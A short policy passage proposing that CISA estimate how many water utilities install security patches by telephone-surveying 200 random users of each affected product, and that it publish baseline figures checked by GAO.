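CISA could collect this figure cheaply by telephone. After each serious flaw in water equipment, it could call 200 randomly chosen utilities that use the product and ask whether they have installed the patch. At half an hour a call, this would take 100 hours. If 40% had not installed it, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. Operators too busy to answer are probably also late with patches, so CISA should call them again and publish the response rate.

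CISA's October strategy already sets a year-long schedule for reviewing its services and reporting progress, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA should publish baseline figures for each measure before the new duties begin. GAO should check them, since CISA would otherwise be evaluating its own work while asking Congress for money.
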